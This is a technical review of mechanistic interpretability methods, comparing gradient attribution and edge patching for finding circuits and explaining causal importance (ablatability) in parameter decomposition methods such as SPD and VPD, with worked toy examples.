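Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits were faithful, rather than comparing them with circuits found by hand. They kept the circuit's edges at their clean values, replaced all the others with reference values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the reference prompt.

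They tested EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. The gaps were largest for choosing verbs that agree with their subjects and for naming a word's category. On the verb task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. On the name task, however, the circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when logit difference was the metric.

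More accurate estimation of patching effects does not fully explain EAP-IG's advantage over EAP. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, but its total error was not consistently smaller. It matched the patching rankings better than EAP only among roughly the top 50 edges.

One possible reason is that EAP-IG measures something slightly different. Blending the prompts changes all the components together, as in the path from *a* = *b* = 0 to *a* = *b* = 1, whereas patching replaces one edge and leaves the rest at their clean values. EAP-IG can therefore give nonzero scores to redundant edges that patching scores as zero. The faithfulness test also replaces many edges at once, so such scores may suit it better.

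### Results on a common benchmark

Results on a few tasks chosen by a method's developers are a weak basis for ranking methods. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested circuit discovery methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the network, and replaces everything outside them with reference values. It then measures the fraction of the full model's logit difference that each circuit preserves. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between this fraction and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of the fraction itself, so methods that find components with a positive effect on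 performance score higher.

The table gives CMD for the three task-model combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could also feasibly patch every edge. Its last two rows come from a later competition.

| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
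| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Edge selection with bootstrapping | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both measures. The version that blends activations was close on CMD but takes more compute, because it repeats the procedure for each layer. Averaging gradients did not always help. On the harder set of science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had a lower CMD (0.18) than the two versions of EAP-IG (0.22 and 0.37).

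Real patching was the best of the original methods on GPT-2 small but did much worse than EAP on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because patching is slow. They also note that patching tests each edge independently, which may not predict what happens when many edges are replaced together. Testing edges independently can't be the whole explanation, since EAP also scores edges independently, and UGS, which learns a mask over many edges at once, did not come first.

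The benchmark is therefore good evidence that gradient scores are useful for building circuits, but not that they accurately estimate patching effects. If that accuracy determined the ranking, actual patching would always rank first. The benchmark's design also favours methods that use reference prompts, because the final test replaces edges with reference values. EAP did worse in most cases when it used average activations instead of reference values.

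Later entries improved the scores mostly by building on gradient methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It had the highest CPR on all three combinations of task and model in the table. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for real patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

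Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how it selected edges. It recalculated the scores on resampled training data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose scores had an unstable sign. This gave very low CMD on several tasks, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, far worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A third team scored whole paths through the network rather than single edges. Its method matched the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small (0.02) but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. The most successful entries in 2025 were still based on gradient attribution.

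### Screening first and patching afterwards

Gradient attribution can be useful even if its estimates are inaccurate for some components. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which real patching or a more rigorous technique can then test. Kramár and colleagues rank all the components by their estimated effects, then patch them in that order and replace each estimate with a measurement. In the Chinchilla example, checking the top 10,000 components would take ten seconds for one prompt pair instead of a month.

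This procedure makes some errors much less harmful than others. If the gradient gives an unimportant component a high score, patching that component reveals the mistake in one forward pass. Patching also corrects the estimate when a component is ranked about right but its effect size is wrong. Only false negatives, important components ranked too low for anyone to check, go uncorrected. Kramár and colleagues report that attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of the other shortcuts they tried.

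Some practitioners go further and report informally that gradient attributions, especially integrated gradients, are almost identical to the effects of ablating each component, both in transformers and in Mamba, a language model architecture that uses recurrence instead of attention. The usual exception is a saturated softmax, where the gradient nearly vanishes. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a version of EAP to find a circuit for the name task in a Mamba model, so the method is at least usable outside transformers.

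Published comparisons vary more than this claim suggests. EAP-IG's correlation with patching was above 0.8, which is consistent with fairly close agreement, but EAP explained only 27% of the variance on the documentation task, which is too little for close agreement. The difference may come from the tasks, models or components studied. Proposed ways to reduce the known errors include AtP\*, which repairs failures from saturated attention and cancelling effects, and the second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026).

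Plain attribution patching estimates the effect of patching one component at a time, so even perfectly accurate estimates will miss whatever that kind of patching misses. When *a* = *b* = 1, for example, its score of zero for each part is exactly the effect of patching that part alone. Nanda acknowledges that the method is badly suited to studying how several components act together.

Gradient methods sometimes flag redundant components that patching would miss. Integrated gradients give *a* and *b* 0.5 each, and Nanda noticed that ordinary attribution patching can give a high score to a head whose loss the network would fully compensate for. He suggests that the compensation cancels the head's effect under full replacement, but not under the small change that a gradient measures. However, a researcher who then patches each candidate alone will measure no effect and discard it as a false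 positive.

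## Importance as ablatability

Ablatability is how much of a component one can remove, together with other unimportant components, without changing the output. Activation patching and gradient attribution instead measure the effect of changing one component. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2025 paper on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) turns ablatability into a score called causal importance, which runs from 0 for a component that one can remove completely to 1 for a component that has to stay intact.

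SPD scores subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of weight matrices, so removing one means scaling down some of the network's weights rather than overwriting an activation. But the definition works for any set of components, and the examples below use single numbers.

### The definition step by step

Take one input *x*. Each subcomponent has a causal importance *g* for that input, and may have a different one on other inputs. The value of *g* sets the lower limit of the subcomponent's mask, the number that multiplies it:

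*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* is any number from 0 to 1

The mask is 1 when *r* = 1, which leaves the subcomponent intact, and falls to *g* when *r* = 0, which is the most removal allowed. If *g* = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if *g* = 1, it is always 1. If *g* = 0.95, the mask can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent.

Every subcomponent has its own *r*. For a given choice of the *r* values, one multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, adds the results back together into weight matrices and runs the network on *x*. The definition requires that:

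for every choice of the *r* values, output with masked weights ≈ output with original weights

With two components, the permitted masks form a rectangle. One corner is (1, 1), the intact network, and the opposite corner is (*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ), where both components are ablated as far as their scores allow. The output has to stay the same over the whole rectangle. Removing all the unimportant components together tests only that opposite corner.

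The number of combinations doubles with each subcomponent that can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their small language model with VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), the 2026 successor to SPD. At an average position in a text, 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use had a *g* above zero. Each of the other 9,800 or so can be present or absent, which gives about 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ combinations at that position, before counting partial removals. That is too many to test, so SPD tries random masks, and VPD also searches for harmful ones.

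The definition includes partial removals because halving a component can change the output even when removing it entirely does not. Suppose *y* = 5 + *a* − *a*² and *a* = 1. Removing *a* leaves *y* at 5, but halving it raises *y* to 5.25. If we tested only full removal, *y* would appear not to depend on *a*. The definition gives *g* = 1 because any lower value would permit a mask that changes *y*.

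A flat slope doesn't make a component unimportant either. If *y* = min(1, *a*) and *a* = 2, the slope is zero, but *y* falls once more than half of *a* is removed, so the lowest value of *g* that meets the condition is 0.5.

The condition says nothing about how low *g* should be. Setting *g* = 1 for every subcomponent always satisfies it, because every mask is then 1 and nothing changes. Raising any score in a valid set of scores also keeps the set valid, since a higher *g* only narrows the range of permitted masks. The informative scores are therefore the lowest ones that still meet the condition. To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty:

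penalty = sum of *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, with *p* greater than 0

Ablatability thus has two parts: a requirement that the output survive every permitted removal, and a preference for permitting as much removal as possible.

### Parts that cancel

Let *y* = 5 + *a* − *b*, with *a* = *b* = 1, so that *y* = 5. With masks, *y* = 5 + *m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ. If *g*ₐ were below 1, the masks could be *m*ₐ = *g*ₐ and *m*ᵦ = 1, and *y* would fall to 4 + *g*ₐ. If *g*ᵦ were below 1, they could be *m*ₐ = 1 and *m*ᵦ = *g*ᵦ, and *y* would rise to 6 − *g*ᵦ. Both parts therefore need *g* = 1 to keep *y* at 5.

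Gradients and single ablations also identify both parts here. The slope is 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, and because the function is linear, multiplying slope by value gives each part's exact contribution. Removing *a* lowers *y* to 4, and removing *b* raises it to 6. Only joint ablation fails to identify them, because removing both leaves *y* at 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a case like this in the VPD paper to explain why they reject a weaker criterion, which requires only that the output be preserved when all the unimportant components are removed together. That criterion could count *a* and *b* as unimportant merely because their effects cancel.

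### Parts that can replace each other

The report's earlier example of redundancy is *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1. With masks, this becomes *y* = min(1, *m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ). *y* is smallest when both masks are at their lower limits, *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ, so it stays at 1 for every *r* exactly when *g*ₐ + *g*ᵦ is at least 1.

| Test | *y* = 5 + *a* − *b* | *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value | 1 for *a*, −1 for *b* | 0 for both |
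| Remove *a* alone | *y* falls from 5 to 4 | *y* stays at 1 |
| Remove *b* alone | *y* rises from 5 to 6 | *y* stays at 1 |
| Remove both | *y* stays at 5 | *y* falls from 1 to 0 |
| Ablatability | *g* = 1 for both | *g*ₐ + *g*ᵦ ≥ 1 |

Single ablation finds the parts in the first example but misses them in the second, while joint ablation does the reverse. Ablatability rules out discarding both parts in either example, because it covers single removals, joint removals and everything in between.

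In the second example, however, the definition doesn't determine which part to keep. The score pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) all meet the condition, and lowering either score in any of them would break it. The choice among them depends on the exponent in the penalty.

| Scores for *a* and *b* | Penalty with *p* = 0.5 | Penalty with *p* = 1 | Penalty with *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
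| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.34 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |

If *p* is below 1, the penalty is lowest when one part gets the whole score, and by symmetry that part can be either *a* or *b*. If *p* is above 1, the penalty is lowest when the score is split evenly. If *p* is exactly 1, every pair of scores that sums to 1 has the same penalty. VPD lowers *p* from 2 to 0.4 during training, so its final penalty favours giving one part the whole score.

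SPD can also use a *p* above 1. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this doesn't reward splitting a needed subcomponent in two, because both halves would still be necessary, so each would have a score near 1 and the total penalty would rise. That argument doesn't apply to redundant parts, which can divide a score between them. If any one of ten interchangeable parts is enough, an even split gives each a *g* of 0.1, and a researcher who ignored everything below 0.2 would discard all ten.

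The scores (1, 0) mean that one can remove *b* as long as *a* stays, not that *b* has no role. A score of *g*ₐ = 1 doesn't mean that removing *a* alone would change the output, because *b* would keep *y* at 1. The VPD paper describes a score of 1 as meaning that one can't ablate the subcomponent without affecting the output, but in this example that is true only if one also removes *b*. The SPD paper is more careful and distinguishes causal importance from causal dependence, in which the output would change if the component were missing. It notes that the two can differ when a network repairs itself.

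Backup components show how far they can separate. Suppose *a* normally supplies the whole output, and *b* does nothing unless part of *a* is missing, in which case it replaces a fraction *k* of the loss:

*y* = *m*ₐ + *k* × *m*ᵦ × (1 − *m*ₐ)

If the backup is perfect (*k* = 1), the lowest valid scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have equal penalties for every exponent. In the second pair, the backup is scored as important and the main component as unimportant, even though the backup was idle in the intact network. Ablatability therefore identifies a set of components that is enough to produce the output, but not necessarily the set that produced it in the intact network.

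An imperfect backup removes the ambiguity. With *k* = 0.7, similar to the repair that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers of their model, removing *a* while *b* stays lowers *y* to 0.7. Unless one tolerates a change of 0.3, the scores (0, 1) then fail and only (1, 0) remains. Since self-repair in language models is usually incomplete, such ambiguity may be less common in practice than the case of a perfect backup suggests, though exactly interchangeable parts would still be ambiguous.

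### Why the strict condition is needed

Requiring the output to survive every combination of removals is stricter than checking that a few components reproduce it when everything else is removed. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the weaker test accepts explanations with no content, even when the goal is only to explain the output on a single input.

Their counterexample is a decomposition with a separate component for every input in the dataset. The component for input *x* has *g* = 1 on *x* and *g* = 0 on all others, and its weights are chosen so that it gives the right output for *x* on its own. One further component, with *g* = 0 everywhere, makes the components sum to the original weights. The decomposition passes the joint test perfectly and needs only one component on each input. But it is a lookup table of the training data, which one could build from the model's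 outputs without examining its internals. It doesn't explain how the model works, and it doesn't cover new inputs.

The problem can be seen in a network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and a dataset containing the inputs 1 and 3. The made-up decomposition splits the weight into a part *P* = 2 for the input 1, a part *Q* = 2 for the input 3, and a remainder *R* = −2, so *P* + *Q* + *R* = 2.

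| Input | Parts kept | Resulting weight | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *P* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | *Q* | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | *P* and *Q* | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | *P* and *R* | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows show the joint test, which the decomposition passes. The other two show that keeping a supposedly unimportant part alongside *P* makes the output wrong. To meet the strict condition, all three parts would need *g* = 1 on both inputs. That would incur three times the penalty of leaving the weight whole, so the strict condition and the penalty together favour leaving it whole.

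The VPD paper calls the strict property mechanistic faithfulness: every set of components that contains the important ones is enough to reproduce the output. It has a practical consequence for combining explanations. Let *S*₁ be the set of components with *g* above zero on input *x*₁, and *S*₂ the corresponding set for *x*₂. Then:

output on *x*₁ using *S*₁ ≈ output on *x*₁ using *S*₁ and *S*₂ together

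output on *x*₂ using *S*₂ ≈ output on *x*₂ using *S*₁ and *S*₂ together

Both lines follow from the definition. A component in *S*₂ but not in *S*₁ has *g* = 0 on *x*₁, so the output on *x*₁ should be the same whether we keep the component at full strength or remove it. The made-up decomposition breaks this rule because combining *P* and *Q* doubles the weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to use this property to build up explanations gradually. A researcher would first explain the network's behaviour on single inputs, combine those explanations into an account of a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets or predicting pronouns, and then combine those accounts into broader ones. They are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

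Even a perfectly robust decomposition would not guarantee a short explanation. The combined set never shrinks as one adds inputs, and over the whole dataset it would include every subcomponent that is ever important. Combining is useful when the same subcomponents recur across many inputs. The combined set also preserves only the outputs, so a researcher still has to work out how its subcomponents interact.

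### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic had already developed a similar definition for input features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines an explanation of a decision as a minimal subset of the input's features that makes the other features irrelevant to the decision. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call such a subset a sufficient reason. As with ablatability, the decision has to stay the same for every combination of values the other features can take.

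Darwiche and Hirth also found counterparts of both worked examples. One of their classifiers gives a positive decision when *Z* is true and *X* and *Y* have the same value. If all three are true, changing *X* alone or *Y* alone reverses the decision, but changing both preserves it. The only sufficient reason contains all three features, just as both parts of 5 + *a* − *b* need *g* = 1.

The case of a college applicant called Greg illustrates redundancy. The college admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The exam and the previous application are together a sufficient reason for his admission, and so are the exam and the work experience. Neither reason is more correct than the other, and they correspond to the scores (1, 0) and (0,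 1).

Darwiche and Hirth deal with this by defining the complete reason for a decision as all of its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For Greg, the complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. Only the exam appears in every sufficient reason, so it is the only feature they call necessary. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) extends necessity to groups of features, at least one of which must remain for the decision to stand. By this definition, "previous application or work experience" is also a necessary reason.

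A list of *g* values can give *a* a score of 1 and *b* a score of 0, or the reverse, but it can't express that one of the two must stay. Reporting every sufficient set would solve this in principle, but Darwiche and Hirth warn that a single decision can have very many. Their analysis also assumes true-or-false features and exact decisions, whereas SPD and VPD have to handle partial masks, approximate outputs and thousands of subcomponents.

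Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies a related idea to the inside of a network. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about which parts of the model compute what. An algorithm then replaces activations with their values on other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference, making as many replacements at once as the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

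Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They had one claim about which heads mattered and two further claims about what those heads depended on. The model kept 88% of its performance when they added only the first further claim, 84% when they added only the second, and 72% when they added both. They had expected a drop, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. Testing several claims together can thus expose errors that look smaller when each claim is tested separately.

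Unlike ablatability, causal scrubbing tests whether a component carries relevant information about the input. Redwood Research object to zero ablation because it tests whether the model can do without the component at all. Causal scrubbing, like optimal ablation, would therefore miss a component that adds the same necessary constant on every input. Ablatability gives that component *g* = 1, because scaling it down removes the constant.

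Ablatability is also a stricter test than causal scrubbing, because its definition covers every permitted mask, whereas causal scrubbing averages over random replacements. Redwood Research acknowledge that false or incomplete hypotheses can pass causal scrubbing, for example when a hypothesis leaves out a component whose only effect on the inputs studied is to lower performance. They proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way most affected the result. VPD later used an adversary for a similar purpose, but its adversary searches over masks rather than hypotheses.

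*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the "for every *r*" condition. It calls a circuit patching-robust if the circuit remains faithful for every feasible replacement of the activations outside it, over a continuous range of inputs. This condition must hold for each input in a chosen reference set, and it is certified by formal verification rather than sampling. Unlike the definition used by SPD and VPD, this one includes an explicit tolerance.

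### What the definition leaves open

The symbol ≈ in the definition doesn't specify how much change to allow. In the example of 5 + *a* − *b*, allowing *y* to move by 0.1 lowers both scores from 1 to 0.9. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fix a number, so the effective tolerance depends on how heavily training penalizes high scores relative to inaccurate outputs. They note that if inactive mechanisms had no influence on the output and the arithmetic were exact, any positive weight on the penalty for high scores would be enough. Inactive parts of real networks usually have a small influence, so the weight affects the scores.

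Tolerating small changes in the output can make scores ambiguous even when no parts are redundant. Suppose 100 parts each add 0.01 to an output of 1, and one accepts changes of up to 0.1. Removing any single part stays within that tolerance, so testing one part at a time would make them all look unimportant. Under ablatability, one can remove parts that contribute 0.1 in total. With *p* below 1, ten parts get a score of 0 and the other ninety get a score of 1, and the choice of the ten is arbitrary. With *p* above 1, all 100 parts get 0.9. Ablatability is much better than the single-part test at preserving many small contributions, but it doesn't give each part a meaningful score.

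Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method permits only replacements that the hypothesis treats as exactly equivalent, but in practice they accept hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly, which they call an inconsistency. Ablatability is likewise strict about which removals to consider and loose about how well the output must be preserved.

A score also depends on how the network is divided. In 5 + *a* − *b*, if we treat *a* − *b* as a single component, its value is 0, so any mask leaves *y* at 5 and the component gets *g* = 0, even though *a* and *b* are each fully important when scored separately. In the redundant example, merging *a* and *b* gives *y* = min(1, 2*m*), which has a unique lowest score of 0.5.

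VPD scores rank-one subcomponents first and groups them into larger components afterwards. Testing the subcomponents separately is stricter than testing the group, because if one can remove two subcomponents in any combination, one can also remove their sum, but the reverse doesn't follow. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether this causes substantial trouble in practice, and suggest that later methods could group subcomponents during training. Treating the whole network as one component would trivially pass the test but explain nothing, so the definition must also require components to be simple.

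SPD and VPD learn the division together with the scores, looking for one in which few subcomponents are important on any one input. This makes the division less arbitrary than a list of heads or neurons chosen in advance, but a claim that some computation is unimportant is still about the particular subcomponents the method found.

Finally, *g* measures how much of a component one can do without, not the size of its effect. If *y* = 100*a* + *b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 and almost no tolerance, *a* and *b* both have *g* = 1, although removing *a* changes *y* a hundred times as much as removing *b*. Unlike a patching effect, *g* also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a component that promotes a behaviour from one that suppresses it.

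A component can have a low score even when removing it has a large effect. With *y* = min(1, *a*), removing *a* lowers *y* by 1 whether *a* is 1, 2 or 10, but *g* is 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, because a larger *a* can be scaled down further before *y* changes. The VPD paper adds that a subcomponent can interact strongly with the activations in its own layer and still have a low score, if later parts of the network suppress its effect.

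In practice, VPD's scores mostly sort subcomponents into those that are needed and those that aren't. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a limitation because subcomponents affect the output to many different degrees. They propose replacing the fixed score with a cut-off that depends on how accurate the description of the model's computation has to be. A rough description would include only the subcomponents with the largest effects, and more exact descriptions would progressively add the rest.

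## How ablatability is estimated

Researchers can't test the definition of ablatability directly, because it covers infinitely many combinations of masks, so they estimate causal importance. They have to find the subcomponents at the same time, since a trained network's weights don't come divided into meaningful parts. APD, SPD and VPD are successive methods for doing both. APD scored the parts by gradient attribution, and SPD and VPD use actual ablations instead.

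### Gradient scores in APD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector *θ* and splits it into components of the same length. The components should add up to *θ*, the network should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it has low rank and occupies few layers.

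Braun and colleagues already had the strict condition in mind, but one of their toy networks had 130 components, which gives about 10³⁹ combinations even without partial removals. They therefore scored each component *P* with a gradient attribution:

*A*(*P*) = √( average over outputs *o* of [ Σᵢ (slope of output *o* with respect to weight *i*) × *P*ᵢ ]² )

Here *P*ᵢ is the part of weight *i* that belongs to the component. The sum in square brackets is the first-order estimate of how much output *o* depends on the component. If a network has two outputs and the estimates are 0.3 and −0.4, the score is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects on different outputs from canceling. The calculation takes one backward pass per output, which is manageable for a toy network but not for a language model with 50,277 possible next tokens.

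APD then keeps the *k* highest-scoring components, adds them together and runs the network with only the resulting weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original. In practice, Braun and colleagues fixed the total number of active components for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more than others.

Inaccurate gradients are only one reason this procedure doesn't fully measure ablatability. The score estimates the effect of removing one component while the others stay in place, so even an exact score would be zero for both *a* and *b* in *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) when *a* = *b* = 1. The reduced network also tests only the complete removal of everything outside the top *k*, which is the weaker joint test.

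Braun and colleagues checked other combinations after training. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, they repeatedly removed a random half of the components. The output changed only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components had also partly taken on a second function, and removing them caused larger errors on inputs that used it.

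In the paper that introduced SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues identified three faults in APD. The most obvious is its memory use, because each component is as large as the whole network. Another is that users have to choose *k* before they know how many components the network uses, and the results were very sensitive to this choice. If *k* is too high, APD has to activate components that an input doesn't need, which spreads one computation over several of them.

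The remaining problem is that the gradient scores themselves can be wrong. When they are, APD activates the wrong components and then trains them to perform computations that belong in other components, so systematic errors in the scores carry over into the decomposition. Braun and colleagues had already raised this concern, using saturated softmax as an example, and had suggested integrated gradients or learned masks instead.

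### Random masks in SPD

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents instead of splitting the whole network into full-size components, as APD does. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a full-size component needs 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one subcomponent needs only 1,536 because it consists of two vectors. The 38,912 subcomponents that VPD later used for a small language model contain about 121 million numbers. The same number of APD components would contain about 1.1 trillion.

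SPD also replaces the gradient score with a prediction. Each subcomponent has its own very small neural network, which predicts the causal importance *g* from a single number, the dot product of the subcomponent's input with its input vector. In most of the toy experiments, this network had 16 hidden neurons. A function then clips the network's output to the range 0 to 1, so *g* can be exactly 0 or 1.

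One step of training works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs, along with the vector that enters each weight matrix.
2. Use the predictors to obtain a *g* for every subcomponent on every input.
3. Draw a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and set its mask to *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.
4. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them back together into weight matrices, run the network and measure how far its output is from the original.
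5. Repeat this with only one matrix masked at a time and the others intact.
6. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictors by gradient descent to reduce the total loss.

The total loss has four terms:

loss = weight error + *β*₁ × (output error with all matrices masked) + *β*₂ × (output error with one matrix masked at a time) + *β*₃ × Σ *g*ᵖ

The weight error is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The coefficients *β*₁, *β*₂ and *β*₃ scale the other terms.

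Since the formula for the mask contains *g*, training can use the output error to correct the predictor directly. Raising *g* raises the mask by 1 − *r* times as much. If *r* = 0.25, raising *g* by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.075. When a higher mask would have reduced the output error, training raises *g*. This works even for a subcomponent with *g* = 0, because its random mask is almost never exactly zero. In APD, a component outside the top *k* receives no such correction.

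One random draw per training step was enough in these experiments. Each draw tests a single combination of removals, but training makes a new draw at each of tens of thousands of steps. The stochastic loss began as a way to check finished decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues credit Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, with suggesting that it be used for training.

### Why each loss fails alone

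The same weights can be divided in many ways with zero weight error. For example, a weight of 2 is the sum of 1 and 1, but also of 5 and −3. If SPD minimised only the output error, the predictors could set every *g* to 1, the trivial solution described earlier. If it minimised only the penalty, they would set every *g* to 0, regardless of the effect on the output.

The weight error is also needed because, with only the output error and the penalty, training could build a different, smaller network that gives the same outputs but explains nothing about the original.

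Masking one matrix at a time also misses redundancy between layers. If two subcomponents in different layers can replace each other, masking one leaves the other intact, so both look unimportant. Masking all the matrices together exposes the redundancy but makes the output error noisier, because so many things change at once. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that the two kinds of masking worked better together than either did alone.

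These losses treat errors in *g* differently depending on their direction. If *g* is too low, some masks will damage the output, which increases the loss. If *g* is too high, the output is unaffected and only the penalty lowers *g*. A high *g* can therefore mean either that the network needs the subcomponent or that the penalty was too weak.

The balance between output error and penalty can be worked out for a very simple case. Let one subcomponent add *s* to the output, and let the loss be the squared output error plus *β* × *g*. With a random mask between *g* and 1, the average squared error is *s*²(1 − *g*)²/3. The total is lowest at:

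*g* = 1 − 3*β*/(2*s*²), or 0 if this is negative

With *β* = 0.01, a subcomponent with an effect of 1 gets *g* = 0.985, one with an effect of 0.2 gets 0.625, and one with an effect of 0.1 gets 0. Under the exact definition, all three would have *g* = 1, because removing any part of them changes the output. In this example, *β* acts as the tolerance that the exact definition lacks and determines which small effects are treated as zero.

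The toy experiments show the same dependence on *β*₃. When it was too low, one input feature activated many subcomponents. When it was too high, the scores of necessary subcomponents fell far below 1 and the output errors grew.

### Results on toy networks

APD and SPD both started with networks for which researchers believed they knew the right answer. The simplest is a toy model of superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions. It squeezes five input features into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

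output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Few features are present at once, and the network needs a column of *W* only when its feature is present. A good decomposition should therefore contain one part for each column. A larger version compresses 40 features into ten numbers.

The table compares the columns of *W* with the closest parts each method found. Direction is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Size is the average length of the part divided by that of the true column, so it should also be 1.

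| Network | APD: direction | APD: size | SPD: direction | SPD: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's parts were 7 to 11% too small. In the five-feature case, Braun and colleagues also had to compute the scores from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

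Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the network. A correct decomposition splits this matrix into as few rank-one pieces as its rank requires, two in the smaller network and ten in the larger. SPD did this and also recovered the columns of *W*, but APD failed to find the right parts.

The comparison was less clear for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function is *y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*), applied to a different input. Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. For the output matrix, APD found about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 that were nearly always active together and so formed a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD was right, partly because its parts reproduce the network's computation more cleanly. However, they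 were unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so this isn't an independent test of which method recovers it.

SPD also decomposed a version of this network with its neurons spread over three layers, while APD worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers. The results for the two-layer and three-layer versions varied with the random starting values. In the two-layer version, SPD's parts contributed slightly more than they should have, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not understand why.

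SPD dropped the gradient scores, but it also switched to rank-one parts, removed *k* and the simplicity penalty, let every part learn from every input, and tested random combinations of removals. Its better results therefore don't show how much harm the gradient scores did. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's undersized parts to the simplicity penalty, and its probable error on the output matrix to a poor choice of *k*. A cleaner experiment would change only APD's gradient score, replacing it with the measured effect of removing each part. Without that experiment, their view that SPD's predictions are probably much better than gradient attributions is plausible but untested.

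### A first application to transformers

When the input is a sequence, each small predictor in SPD receives one number from one position, so it can't take the rest of the text into account. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" produce the same number, the predictor gives them the same score, even though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". They added a small attention layer so that the predictor could use the other positions.

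This was tested on a two-layer transformer trained to repeat a pattern. A special token appears once in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two steps of attention. The first step records, at the position after the first special token, which token came before it. The second step, at the final special token, uses that record to find the position and copy the token there.

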